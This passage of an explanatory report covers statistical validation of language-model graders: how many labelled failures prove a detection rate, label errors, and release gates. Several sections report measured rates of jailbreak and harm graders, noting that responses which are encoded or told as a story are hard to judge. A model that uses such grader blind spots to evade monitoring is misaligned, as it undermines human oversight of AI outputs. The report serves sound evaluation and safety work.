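In aerospace, AFGROW's *Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design* objects that passing the test shows very little about how good an inspector is, since even one who never misses a crack can claim only a 90% detection rate. It reports that the US Air Force prefers to estimate the whole curve of detection rate against crack size. That requires cracks of many sizes, and it works because size largely determines how hard a crack is to find.

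### Good graders that fail and weak graders that try again

A 29-failure test with no misses allowed also rejects many graders that are good enough. A grader with a true rate of 95% catches all 29 only 23% of the time. Even at 97.6%, the chance of passing is about 50%, as AFGROW calculates for crack inspectors. *Optimizing Probability of Detection Point Estimate Demonstration* (Koshti, 2017) therefore treats an acceptable chance of passing as one of the aims when planning a test.

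A longer test that tolerates some misses is fairer to good graders and just as strict with weak ones. Each test in this table gives a grader with a true rate of 90% about a 5% chance of passing:

| Labelled failures | Misses allowed | Chance that a true 95% grader passes | Cost of finding the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | $23,200 |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | $36,800 |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | $48,800 |
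| 103 | 5 | 59% | $82,400 |
| 180 | 11 | 81% | $144,000 |

The number of failures needed to prove the rate depends heavily on how far the grader's true detection rate exceeds the requirement. *KinyaMed* (2026), which plans a medical test set, calculated how many critical cases would give an 80% chance of proving a detection rate above 91%. It would take 145 cases if the true rate was 97%, 365 if it was 95%, and 1,535 if it was 93%. (These figures allow a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%.) A company that suspects its grader only just meets the requirement may do better to improve the grader before paying for a test.

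A team whose grader fails the test will naturally want to try again. If each attempt uses a fresh set of 29 failures, a grader with a true detection rate of 90% has a 5% chance of passing any one test but a 13% chance of passing at least one of three. The company can correct for this by deciding in advance how many attempts to allow and making each one harder. If it allows three, requiring the grader to catch 39 out of 39 failures on each attempt keeps its overall chance of passing just under 5%.

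ASTM describes a second chance of this kind for aerospace inspectors, in which an inspector who misses one of the 29 cracks may be given 17 more and qualifies by finding them all. A result of 45 out of 46 proves 90% if the test was fixed at 46 cracks from the start. If the extra cracks are added only after a single miss, an inspector with a true rate of 90% passes the procedure about 7% of the time. The early NASA standard requires evidence that a failed inspector's skills have improved before any retest.

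Retesting a grader on the same failures is worse than drawing new ones. The team reads the failures the grader missed, adds instructions to cover them and runs the test again. After a few rounds, almost any grader will catch all 29, but this shows only that its instructions fit those 29 conversations. For this reason, Husain and Shankar reserve their test set for a single final measurement. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) likewise recommends tuning a grader on data separate from the human-labelled set and rechecking an improved grader on examples held back for that purpose. Once a team has looked at the failures in a test, it can still use them to develop the grader, but it needs new ones for the next proof.

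### Cheaper ways to collect failures

Reading conversations at random is expensive because 199 of every 200 are good. Reading only those that the grader flagged is cheaper, but it can't measure the grader's detection rate. About one in six flagged conversations is a failure, so finding 29 failures takes around 173 reviews and costs about $690. The grader has caught all 29 by definition, so it would score 100% whatever its true rate.

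Mixing failures that the grader itself flagged into a random set also inflates its measured detection rate, though by less than using flagged failures alone. If half of the test failures come from the grader's own flags and half from random reading, a grader that catches 80% of failures will score about 90%. Failures flagged by a different grader are safer only if the two graders miss different failures, and two language models given the same instructions often miss the same ones. Customer complaints don't depend on any grader, but they over-represent failures that customers notice.

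Husain and Shankar suggest reading at least 30 conversations by hand and then asking an AI coding agent to look for similar problems in the rest. This is a quick way to collect examples for developing a grader, but a final test that used failures found this way would over-represent the kinds that a language model can recognise.

Reviewers can also sample the flagged and passed conversations separately, then weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose they read 200 flagged conversations and find 33 failures, then read 1,000 passed ones and find 1. Combining these counts without weighting gives a detection rate of 33 out of 34, or 97%. But each flagged conversation in the sample represents about 12 others, and each passed one about 98. With those weights, the estimate is 394 failures caught and 98 missed, which gives the correct rate of 80%.

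*Inside-Out* (2025) used this method to check a grader that marks factual answers. It hand-checked 135 of the 2,887 answers that the grader had accepted despite different wording from the reference, found 129 correct, and scaled the result up to the whole group. The grader rejected 311,324 answers, so a single wrongly rejected answer in the sample can represent many others.

For the same reason, weighting removes the bias but barely reduces how much reviewers must read. Finding one failure among 1,000 passed conversations is compatible with about 460 misses a month, so the company in the example would have proved a detection rate of only 46%. To prove 90% for a grader that truly catches 95%, reviewers would have to read about 5,500 passed conversations without finding a failure, compared with 5,800 for plain random reading.

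Much larger savings are possible when the aim is to measure overall agreement, which rare misses barely affect. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues estimated agreement with up to 85% fewer human labels by grouping search results according to the language model's verdict.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends assigning more human ratings to the kinds of evaluation where the model's ratings are less predictable. The company could read more of the conversations that its grader only just passed, which would make the estimate more precise if most misses are there. To prove the rate, it would still need to read many of the conversations that the grader passed with confidence, because failures that the grader's instructions don't cover will be among them.

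**Writing failures.** The company can also have people or a language model write failures, or edit mistakes into real conversations. This may be the only practical way to get enough rare, severe failures. If 20 of the 500 monthly failures are severe, the company would have to review 295,000 randomly chosen conversations to find the 59 severe failures it needs to prove a 95% detection rate for them.

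NASA also accepts artificial flaws, but the early standard requires specimens that represent the real part and the real flaw, and calls fatigue-cracked specimens the most accepted kind. Failures that people write for a test are often too obvious. Similarly, according to AFGROW, cracks so large that inspectors almost always find them add very little information to a test. Writers also include only failures they have thought of. If they don't know that the refund policy has expired, they won't write a conversation that wrongly quotes the old one.

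Written failures may also be less varied than their number suggests. *KinyaMed* generated its examples from a small set of seed phrases and warns that the effective sample size is closer to the number of seeds than to the number of examples. If the company writes 299 variations of 20 basic failures and the grader catches them all, the test may prove a detection rate of about 86% instead of 99%. Even a few real failures are a useful check. If the grader catches all 59 written failures but only 6 of 10 real ones, the written ones are too easy.

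Koshti and colleagues offer a different method for spacecraft engineers, who often find it difficult to produce 29 flawed specimens. It needs fewer specimens because it uses the strength of each signal as well as whether the signal crossed the threshold. It works only for instruments whose signal depends on the size of the flaw, and it makes assumptions about how the signals are distributed. A grader's score isn't guaranteed to depend on the failure in a similar way, since a failure its instructions don't cover may score the same as a good conversation.

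### Wrong labels in the test set

Reviewers also make mistakes, and when failures are rare, even a very low error rate can distort the measured detection rate. Suppose 100,000 conversations include 500 real failures, and reviewers recognise all of them but wrongly fail one good conversation in a thousand. They would label about 600 conversations as failures, about 100 of which would be good. If a grader caught all 500 real failures and also flagged about 2 of those 100 good conversations, its measured detection rate would be about 84%, even though it missed no real failures.

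In a test with no misses allowed, a single wrong label can make a perfect grader fail. If 5% of the labelled failures are actually good conversations and the grader correctly passes them, it has only a 23% chance of flagging all 29, the same as a grader that misses 5% of real failures. Correcting these labels adds only about $140 to a test that cost $23,200 to assemble, because a second person needs to check only the conversations that the first reviewer marked as failures.

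Failures that reviewers overlook are harder to deal with, because they never enter the test set. If reviewers overlook failures at random, the measured rate is still about right. But reviewers and graders may miss the same subtle cases. Suppose reviewers overlook 50 of the 500 failures, and all 50 are among the 100 that the 80% grader missed. The grader then appears to catch 400 out of 450, or 89%.

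Showing reviewers the grader's verdict encourages this kind of overlap. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) lists this as a weakness of its own study, because the labelling form displayed the verdict and biased the human labels towards it. A reviewer who sees "pass" beside a doubtful conversation is more likely to agree, and if that "pass" was wrong, the test doesn't count the failure. The company should hide the verdict until the human label is final.

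To avoid bias, a recheck of the labels should cover every labelled failure, including those the grader flagged. Rechecking only the labels that the grader disagrees with can remove apparent misses but leaves in place wrong labels that match its verdict, so the measured detection rate can only go up.

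## What detection rates graders reach, and why they change

Graders' detection rates in recent tests range from below 25% to about 95%. The lowest was in Jain and colleagues' study of feedback on student programs, where most models accepted nearly everything, and the highest was in a narrow check of advice about pictures. Almost every paper on jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) depends on an automated grader, but researchers rarely check these graders, according to Gao's *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026).

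### Rates measured in 2025 and 2026

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, did check the grader for its jailbreak benchmark, which measures how often jailbreak prompts draw hazardous responses from a model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grader passed 16.4% of hazardous responses, a detection rate of 83.6%. The grader also flagged 37.9% of safe responses, a very high false-alarm rate.

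The grader is a group of language models that work in stages. They look for a refusal, decode any disguised text, and then score whether the response treats the harm as acceptable and whether it gives usable help. MLCommons tuned the group to keep misses low, which raised false alarms. Both error rates are still above its target, which it doesn't state as a number. It says the errors arise because people also find these responses hard to judge, especially when they are encoded or told as a story, and disagreement among people limits how well any grader can match their labels.

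The 83.6% comes from 859 labelled responses, but MLCommons doesn't say how many were hazardous, so nobody else can calculate a lower confidence bound. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and one person labelled the rest. MLCommons also used these labels to choose among candidate graders, which probably makes the chosen grader look slightly better than it is.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the missing counts for a different grader. Their organisation, FAR.AI, tests whether jailbreaks can get a model to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Its grader uses GPT-5.4-mini to give each response three scores, and flags the response only if all three are high enough. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 responses and judged 246 to be successful jailbreaks. The grader missed 58 of those, a detection rate of 76.4%.

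The lowest rate among these newer studies, 47.9%, is from Microsoft. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had GPT-5 check 1,250 responses for each of four kinds of harm, for a total of 5,000 verdicts. Trained annotators had found harm in 146 of these cases, and GPT-5 caught 70 of them. It caught 91.7% of the harm in the prompts that led to the responses.

The table adds two results from an earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark, which Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) describe in *AILuminate Security*.

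| Source | What the grader looked for | Labelled failures | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | Hazardous responses to jailbreaks | Not stated | 83.6% | 37.9% |
| Goel and colleagues | Hazardous responses to jailbreaks | Not stated | 82.9% | 29.7% |
| Goel and colleagues | Unsafe advice about a picture, no jailbreak | Not stated | 94.5% | 9.0% |
| Timm and colleagues | Successful jailbreaks | 246 | 76.4% | 2.3% |
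| Hu and colleagues | Harmful prompts | 854 | 91.7% | about 4% |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful responses | 146 | 47.9% | 4.8% |

The picture task was easy by design. Every prompt included either "Should I do this?" or "I am going to do this", so any encouragement counted as unsafe.

None of the graders that checked for jailbroken or harmful responses reaches 0.90, the detection rate the customer-service company needs to stay within its $5,000 budget if each miss costs $100. If each miss costs $1,000, all of them would pass the break-even test, which requires a detection rate between 0.22 and about 0.50, depending on the false-alarm rate. This comparison is rough because a grader's performance on jailbreaks is weak evidence of how well it would perform on refund questions.

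A grader with a high detection rate can also cost more than it saves. Goel and colleagues published both error rates for all five graders they considered. The last two columns below apply those rates to the invented company and add the cost of reading flagged conversations to the harm from misses.

| Candidate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Monthly cost at $100 a miss | Monthly cost at $1,000 a miss |
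|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen) | 82.9% | 29.7% | $128,000 | $205,000 |
| 2 | 15.2% | 1.3% | $48,000 | $429,000 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 75.9% | $310,000 | $361,000 |
| 4 | 61.4% | 12.9% | $72,000 | $246,000 |
| 5 | 62.7% | 18.2% | $92,000 | $260,000 |

At $1,000 a miss, MLCommons's choice is also the cheapest for the company. At $100 a miss, it costs more than twice as much as having no grader, which would leave $50,000 of harm a month. The only candidate that costs less than having no grader misses 85% of failures and saves just $2,000. MLCommons can tolerate more false alarms because hazardous responses are much more common under attack than failures are in the company's conversations. MLCommons mainly uses the grader to rank models against a reference model, and it says the earlier version's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

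### How to read a published rate

The same number of misses can look small or large depending on what a paper divides it by. The Microsoft grader missed 76 of the 146 harmful cases, a miss rate of 52%, but those misses are only 1.5% of its 5,000 verdicts. FAR.AI's 58 misses are 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and 9.7% of all the responses it labelled. When a paper reports misses only as a share of all outputs, dividing that share by the failure rate gives the miss rate. For the Microsoft grader, 1.5% divided by 2.9% is about 52%.

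The detection rate also depends on what counts as one failure. Microsoft scored each kind of harm separately, so a hateful response that the grader flagged only as violent would be both a miss and a false alarm. A company that only needs to decide whether to send the response to a reviewer would count it as caught, so the detection rate per response could be higher than 47.9%.

How researchers choose the test examples can change the detection rate even more. FAR.AI's 246 successful jailbreaks all came from a set of 400 responses, balanced so that the grader had flagged about half. Of the 194 responses it flagged, 188 were real successes, and of the 206 it passed, 58 were, so its detection rate was 76%. Suppose that in ordinary testing the grader flags only one response in five, and the share of real successes within each group stays the same. Its detection rate would then be about 46%, because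 a much larger share of the responses would be in the passed group, which contains all the misses.

A measured detection rate can rise when researchers recheck only the cases where the grader and the labeller disagree. By FAR.AI's original labels, the grader missed 74 of 260 successes, a detection rate of 71.5%. Reviewers who couldn't see the grader's verdict relabelled the disagreements. They decided that 16 of the 74 weren't successes and that 2 apparent false alarms were real catches, which raised the rate to 76.4%. This kind of recheck doesn't correct any mistakes that the grader and the labeller share.

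Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are real failures, is a poor substitute for the detection rate or the false-alarm rate because it depends on how common failures are. GPT-5's false-alarm rate was about the same on Microsoft's prompts and responses, yet its precision was 82% on prompts and 23% on responses. Much of the difference arose because harm was about six times as common in the prompts.

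### Why a validated rate changes

A grader's overall detection rate is an average of its rates on different kinds of failure, weighted by how often each kind occurs:

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

Each w is one kind's share of all failures, and each d is the grader's detection rate for that kind. The overall rate can therefore change with the mix of failures, even if the grader stays the same. FAR.AI's grader caught 39 of 44 successful cyber jailbreaks (89%) but only 40 of 60 in biology (67%). If nine in ten failures were cyber and the rest biology, it would catch 86% overall. With the proportions reversed, it would catch 69%.

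**New kinds of prompt.** MLCommons tested its picture grader on ordinary prompts but then used it on jailbroken ones, which the 94.5% doesn't cover. For text, MLCommons anticipated the problem and replaced the grader from its ordinary safety benchmark, partly because it had designed that grader for settings where most responses are safe, and partly because some of the grader's component models couldn't process the longest prompts.

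In the calibration test, the text grader had a detection rate of 83.6% and a false-alarm rate of 37.9%. At those rates, it would flag 37.9% of responses if all of them were safe, and more if some were hazardous. But when MLCommons ran version 1.0 of the benchmark, the grader flagged only 18.65% of responses under attack, so at least one of the two rates must have been much lower in that run.

A lower false-alarm rate is the more likely explanation. The benchmark may have produced more plain refusals than the calibration set contained, and the grader passes those at its first stage. That would be an improvement, but the result doesn't show whether the detection rate also changed. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark's unsafe-response rates as precise. They also acknowledge that the calibration set contained no examples of two attacks they added later.

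A grader's detection rate may change when it grades a new model. The human labels in MLCommons's calibration set varied more with the model that wrote the response than with the person who labelled it, and MLCommons plans to draw its next set from more models. But FAR.AI's grader had similar miss rates on two models, missing 25% of successful jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23% of those of Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues argue that such errors don't affect their comparison of models.

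But their sample contained no confirmed successes against Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The labellers first counted five against GPT-5.5, all of which the grader had missed, but the reviewers later reclassified all five as unsuccessful. So the grader's detection rate on those two models is unknown. A company faces the same difficulty when it improves its assistant, because the new version produces fewer failures to test the grader on.

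A grader's detection rate can depend heavily on which model does the grading. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 the same instructions, and GPT-5 caught 47.9% of harmful responses while DeepSeek caught 32.2%. Yet DeepSeek had the higher accuracy, 96.2% compared with 93.4%, because it raised fewer false alarms. A team that switched from GPT-5 to DeepSeek and tracked only agreement with humans would think its grader had improved. Both models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

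Adding examples to the instructions made less difference. GPT-5's average detection rate rose to 51.8% with examples taken from responses. The researchers attribute most of the remaining errors to responses that explain or educate, and to words that sound harmful out of context. A grader that works well on short, direct questions may have trouble with long answers for the same reasons.

### Misses that matter more than others

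FAR.AI tested its grader in five domains. The grader's 76% average doesn't show that it did worst in biology, where successful misuse could kill many people.

A severity-weighted detection rate counts each failure in proportion to the harm that catching it would prevent:

severity-weighted rate = preventable harm from the failures caught / preventable harm from all failures

In the earlier example, with 480 routine and 20 severe failures a month, the preventable harm comes to $50,000. The grader that caught 90% of failures but missed every severe one left $27,500 of that harm unprevented, so its severity-weighted rate is only 45%. A grader that catches every severe failure but misses 100 routine ones, at $50 each, has an ordinary rate of 80% and a severity-weighted rate of 90%. Its $5,000 in losses just fits the budget.

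To stay within the loss budget B, the severity-weighted detection rate must be at least 1 − B/H, where H is the preventable harm from all failures in a month. In this example, the minimum is 0.90.

Weighting failures by severity can also make a rule look better. Hu and colleagues considered sending a response to review only if the prompt was harmful. That would have caught 109 of the 141 harmful responses in their collection, or 77%. Of the 32 it would have missed, 29 were of low severity, 3 were medium and none were high. With invented weights of 1 for low, 10 for medium and 100 for high severity, the detection rate rises to 95%. The calculation assumes that people have labelled every prompt correctly, so an automated version would probably do worse.

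The drawback is that a few severe cases largely determine the result. In the Microsoft collection, only 7 of the 141 harmful responses were of high severity, but they account for 59% of the total harm under those weights. Catching all seven would show only that a grader detects at least 65% of high-severity failures. A company should report the severity-weighted rate alongside the number of severe failures in the test, and keep a separate minimum detection rate for severe failures.

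### Safety margins and retesting

Since the detection rate can change after the test, the company should aim higher than the minimum its budget requires. But even a generous margin protects it only against small changes. At $100 a miss, the company's budget covers 50 misses a month. A grader that catches 95% of the 500 known failures misses 25, leaving room for 25 more. A new kind of failure that the grader never flags would use up that margin if it occurred in one conversation in 4,000.

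At $1,000 a miss, the company can afford only five misses. Even a grader that caught every known failure would miss more than five if more than one conversation in 20,000 contained the new kind of failure.

A margin works better against changes in how often known kinds of failure occur. If the grader catches at least 90% of every kind, the overall rate stays at or above 90% however their proportions change. Showing this for five kinds takes at least 145 labelled failures, 29 for each kind, instead of 29 in total. If some kinds are rare, finding enough examples also takes many more conversations. The company could start with the kinds that do the most harm.

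The cost of a retest depends on what has changed. If the company changes the grader's model or instructions, it can run the old and new graders on the same labelled failures without paying for new labels. This will reveal a drop like the one from GPT-5 to DeepSeek, as long as nobody has used those failures to tune either grader. The company should compare catches and false alarms separately.

If the assistant changes, or customers start using it for something new, the old failures may no longer represent the failures the grader needs to catch. The company then needs to collect new conversations and have people label them. It also needs to relabel the test set if it changes its definition of a failure, since a response that used to pass may now fail.

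Goel and colleagues suggest some cheaper checks between full tests. A team can reword or restyle the outputs and see whether the grader's verdicts change, or keep a small, rotating set of difficult cases that every version of the grader must handle consistently. They also suggest choosing a grader from a different provider than the model it checks, so the two are less likely to share blind spots.

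The company can also watch the share of conversations that the grader flags, which costs nothing. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, that share can stay below 2% only if one of the rates has changed. But a normal share doesn't mean that the grader still works, as the example of the expired refund policy showed.

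## Using the grader as a release gate

A release gate turns many verdicts into one decision, and how good the grader has to be depends on the rule for making that decision. The company could block a new version as soon as a person confirms a single failure, or only when the version's estimated failure rate is above a limit. A fairly weak grader can be good enough for the first rule. Under the second, when failures are rare, even a strong grader may add less to the estimate than the human labels needed to calibrate it.

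### Blocking on any confirmed failure

Under the first rule, the new version handles a set of test conversations, the grader flags some of them, and people read the flagged ones. One confirmed failure blocks the release. People need to check the flags because the grader raises about 20 false alarms per 1,000 good conversations, so a gate that blocked on any flag would block every version.

A bad version gets through only if the grader misses every failure in the test. Let p be the version's failure rate and d the grader's detection rate. Each test conversation then has a probability of p × d of being a failure that the grader catches. If the conversations are independent and reviewers recognise every failure they read, the chance of catching nothing in n conversations is

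(1 − pd)ⁿ

The table applies this to a version that fails in 0.5% of conversations.

| Detection rate | Chance of passing 1,000 test cases | Cases needed to cut that chance to 5% | Cost of reading the flags from those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 665 | $65 |
| 0.6 | 5.0% | 998 | $91 |
| 0.2 | 37% | 2,995 | $250 |

For a 5% risk, the number of cases needed is roughly 3 / (pd), so a grader with a third of the detection rate needs three times as many. Extra cases add little cost because people read only the flagged ones. Using the weakest grader in the table instead of the best adds about $185 of reading per release, whereas finding enough failures to prove a detection rate of 0.9 costs about $23,200. On these figures, the company should run more test cases before it pays for a better grader.

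The detection rate in the formula should be the lower confidence bound. For a grader that caught 27 of 30 labelled failures, that bound is 76%. Using it instead of the observed 90% doubles the estimated risk at 1,000 cases from 1.1% to 2.2%.

A typical test set of about 100 examples is too small for a release gate if it comes from ordinary traffic, because even the 90% grader would let the bad version through 64% of the time. A set of that size can work if the team picks cases that tend to cause failures, such as past bugs. If a bad version fails on 5% of those cases, a 60% grader running on 100 of them would let it through about 5% of the time.

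The rule is also very strict. The company's present assistant fails in 0.5% of conversations, so a gate with 1,000 cases and a grader that catches 90% of failures would block it 99 times out of 100. The rule makes more sense for failures that the company never wants to release, such as the 20 severe ones a month in the earlier example. But those occur in only 0.02% of conversations, so a gate with 1,000 cases would pass a version with that rate 84% of the time. Reducing that risk to 5% would take about 16,600 cases, and someone would have to read about 330 false alarms.

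### When the grader misses a whole type of failure

More test cases make up for a weaker grader only if its misses are independent. Suppose there are ten equally common types of failure, and the grader catches every failure of nine types and none of the tenth, for an average detection rate of 90%. If a bad version's failures are spread evenly over the ten types, the formula still holds and 1,000 cases leave a risk of 1.1%.

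But a bad version often has one new fault, like the expired refund policy. If all its failures belong to a single type, and each type is equally likely, the average risk is

0.9 × (1 − p)ⁿ + 0.1

With 1,000 cases the risk is 10.6%, and no number of cases brings it below 10%. Adding cases would help more if the grader caught even a few failures of the tenth type. If it caught 5% of them, about 12,000 cases would cut the risk for that type to 5%.

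For this gate, a minimum detection rate for every type is therefore more useful than a high average. With 1,000 cases, a grader that catches 60% of each type keeps the risk at 5% whichever type the new fault belongs to, so it is safer than the grader with the 90% average and the blind spot. To prove the 60% rate, the grader must catch all of 6 labelled failures of each type. That takes 60 labelled failures in total, about twice the 29 needed to prove a 90% average. Finding them at random would take reading at least 12,000 conversations.

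This protects only against known types of failure, so the company still needs random audits.

### Blocking when the failure rate is too high

Most products can't promise zero failures, so the second kind of gate sets a limit, a, on the failure rate. The share of outputs that the grader flags is a distorted measure of that rate, because misses lower it and false alarms raise it. With a false-alarm rate of f, the grader flags a share of

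f + (d − f)p

A limit of a on the failure rate therefore becomes a limit of f + (d − f)a on the share flagged. Solving for p gives the failure rate itself:

p = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose the company sets the limit at 0.5%, and its grader has a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The adjusted limit is then 2.44%. For a version exactly at the limit, 1.99 percentage points of that are false alarms and only 0.45 are detected failures. The grader would still flag 2.00% of conversations from a version that never fails, so the two versions' flag rates differ by only 0.44 percentage points.

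Small errors in the false-alarm rate can therefore reverse the decision. If that rate is really 1.5% on the new version, the gate will pass a version that fails in 1.06% of conversations, about twice the limit. If it is 2.5%, the gate will block even a version that never fails. An error in the detection rate matters much less. If the true detection rate is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the gate will pass versions that fail in up to 0.56% of conversations.

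### A test that allows for the grader's errors

A company knows its grader's two rates only from a labelled sample. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a release test that takes this uncertainty into account. It presumes that the version's failure rate is at or above the limit and aims to release such a version at most 5% of the time. It has five steps:

1. People label a small random sample of outputs, and the grader judges the same outputs. Comparing the two gives estimates of d and f.
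2. The grader alone judges a much larger sample, which gives the share flagged.
3. The team calculates the adjusted limit, a′ = f + (d − f)a.
4. It lowers that limit by 1.645 standard errors.
5. It releases the version only if the share flagged is below the lowered limit.

The square of the standard error has three parts:

a′(1 − a′)/n + a²d(1 − d)/m₁ + (1 − a)²f(1 − f)/m₀

Here n is the number of outputs that only the grader judged, m₁ the number of labelled failures and m₀ the number of labelled good outputs. More grader verdicts shrink the first part at almost no cost, but the other two shrink only with more human labels.

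Suppose the company labels 1,000 random conversations, about 5 of them failures, and has the grader judge another 100,000. The standard error is about 0.45 percentage points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. Allowing for that error lowers the limit from 2.44% to 1.70%. A version that never fails produces 2.00%, so it would pass only about a quarter of the time.

People could clear the same version without the grader by reading 598 random conversations, which would cost $2,392. If they find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.5%. The company would need about 6,900 labels, at a cost of $27,600, for the grader-based test to give a perfect version an 80% chance of passing.

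Feng and colleagues worked out when their test beats one that uses the human labels alone. With large samples, it is less likely to block a good version if

(d − f)² > [a²d(1 − d)/p + (1 − a)²f(1 − f)/(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)]

For a version just under the 0.5% limit, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 4.0, so the condition fails. The company would need about five times as many labels with the grader as without it. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.35% would meet the condition, but raising the detection rate would not, even at 100%. If the false-alarm rate stays at 2%, the grader starts to reduce the number of labels needed when the limit and the failure rate are both around 3%.

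*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives a similar condition for estimating a score. None of the seven graders it tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although the stronger ones came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

### What the experiments found

Feng and colleagues tested their method on three datasets with failure rates far above the company's. Jigsaw contains online comments labeled for toxicity, and Hate Speech Offensive contains labeled tweets. For these two, small language models classified the text, and other models judged whether each classification was right. The third dataset, SafeRLHF, has human safety labels for responses from Alpaca-7B, an older open model. Each experiment had 1,000 trials with fresh samples.

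On the comment datasets, all the methods kept wrong releases to about 5%. When the grader was accurate, the grader-based test blocked far fewer acceptable models than a test using only human labels. It also did better when the classifier made many mistakes. On SafeRLHF, it also had a clear advantage when the grader was reliable. In simulations with a detection rate of 95%, the advantage had disappeared by the time the false-alarm rate reached 50%.

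Either test could still give the wrong answer in a single trial. In one, a classifier was wrong on 41% of tweets and the limit was 30%. From only 25 labelled tweets, the grader-based test estimated a false-alarm rate of 53%, which raised the adjusted limit to 67%. The grader flagged 45% of tweets, so the test approved the classifier. The Rogan-Gladen correction would have given a negative failure rate, an obvious sign that the false-alarm estimate was too high. In another trial, the 25 labels happened to include only 3 errors, so the human-only test approved a classifier that the grader-based test correctly blocked.

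The guarantee also relies on a normal approximation, which Feng and colleagues warn may be imprecise when failures are rare or the labelled set is very small, the conditions in which the company needs the guarantee. They suggest exact bounds as a future improvement.

A rival method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), usually did better in these experiments, especially with poor graders. It starts from the failure rate that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it using the grader's verdicts:

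failure rate among labels + λ × (share flagged in large sample − share flagged among labels)

The original method sets the weight λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, uses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. If the grader's verdicts carry no information, that weight is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. For the company's 90% grader, the best weight is about 0.18, and even with unlimited grader verdicts it would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 16%. With the weight fixed at 1, the company would need four times as many human labels as it would without the grader.

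Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* uses known bounds on the grader's accuracy and reports more precise estimates than PPI. Feng and colleagues also found that such bounds helped, but warn that a wrong bound can lead to too many wrong releases.

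### Reusing labels from the previous version

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that PPI's estimate is biased if the failure rate in the labelled sample differs from the new version's, so a team using PPI needs to label outputs from the version it wants to judge. If the grader's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, the Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this bias, and a team might label one sample and reuse it for every release.

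*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same estimated grader error rates can reverse their ranking. The models answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, and Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The corrected results put Gemma behind by 33 points with one grader and 22 points with another, and neither confidence interval included zero. Both graders were much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's, so one set of error rates couldn't fit both models. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14 to 15 points.

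The graders in that test were weak. Their d − f was between about 0.1 and 0.5, and the correction divides by d − f, so any mismatch in error rates grew two- to tenfold. The company's grader has a d − f of 0.88, so it hardly magnifies errors. But failures are so rare that a half-percentage-point shift in the false-alarm rate can hide a doubling of failures. Even with 1,000 new labels, the company couldn't reliably detect a shift that small, because the standard error of the measured false-alarm rate is about 0.44 percentage points.

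### A gate that flagged nothing

All these methods assume that the grader's verdicts reach the gate, but in *Catching One in Five* they didn't. Researchers at Lumivate studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand with English- and Mandarin-speaking customers. A program generated conversations with five to nine customer messages, a language-model grader scored them, and people read the full transcripts to see what had gone wrong.

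In one batch, people identified nine recurring problems, and the automated checks had caught two of them (22%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 separate defects, but the gate flagged no conversations. A third review confirmed 85 of 147 suspected defects. Several of the problems the gate missed were old bugs that had come back after a fix, which are the kind a release gate should catch.

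The grader had detected many of these problems. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and a keyword search classed 114 of those notes as problems with order confirmation or cart contents. But the grader's scoring form had only three categories (customer intent, brand voice and personalisation), and 113 of those 114 conversations lost marks for brand voice.

The gate did not use the scores or the notes. It blocked a release only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or failed a fixed check. It did report 121 failures in an earlier set of 381 conversations, but in every one the agent had not replied.

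The result of 0 out of 23 therefore measures the gate, and the grader's own detection rate could be much higher. Connecting the notes to the gate could help it catch failures, but people might then have to check more than half of all test cases, since the grader wrote notes for 57% of conversations. The study didn't measure how often those notes were wrong.

The connection alone wouldn't fix every miss, because the grader was also weak on whole types of failure. It did best on faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, and much worse when it had to compare several turns. In one scenario, the customer mentions a dairy allergy after filling the cart and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's response, the grader has to check the allergy against items from earlier in the conversation. The scoring form also had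 no category for the areas where 15 of the 30 recurring problems that people found across the batches occurred.

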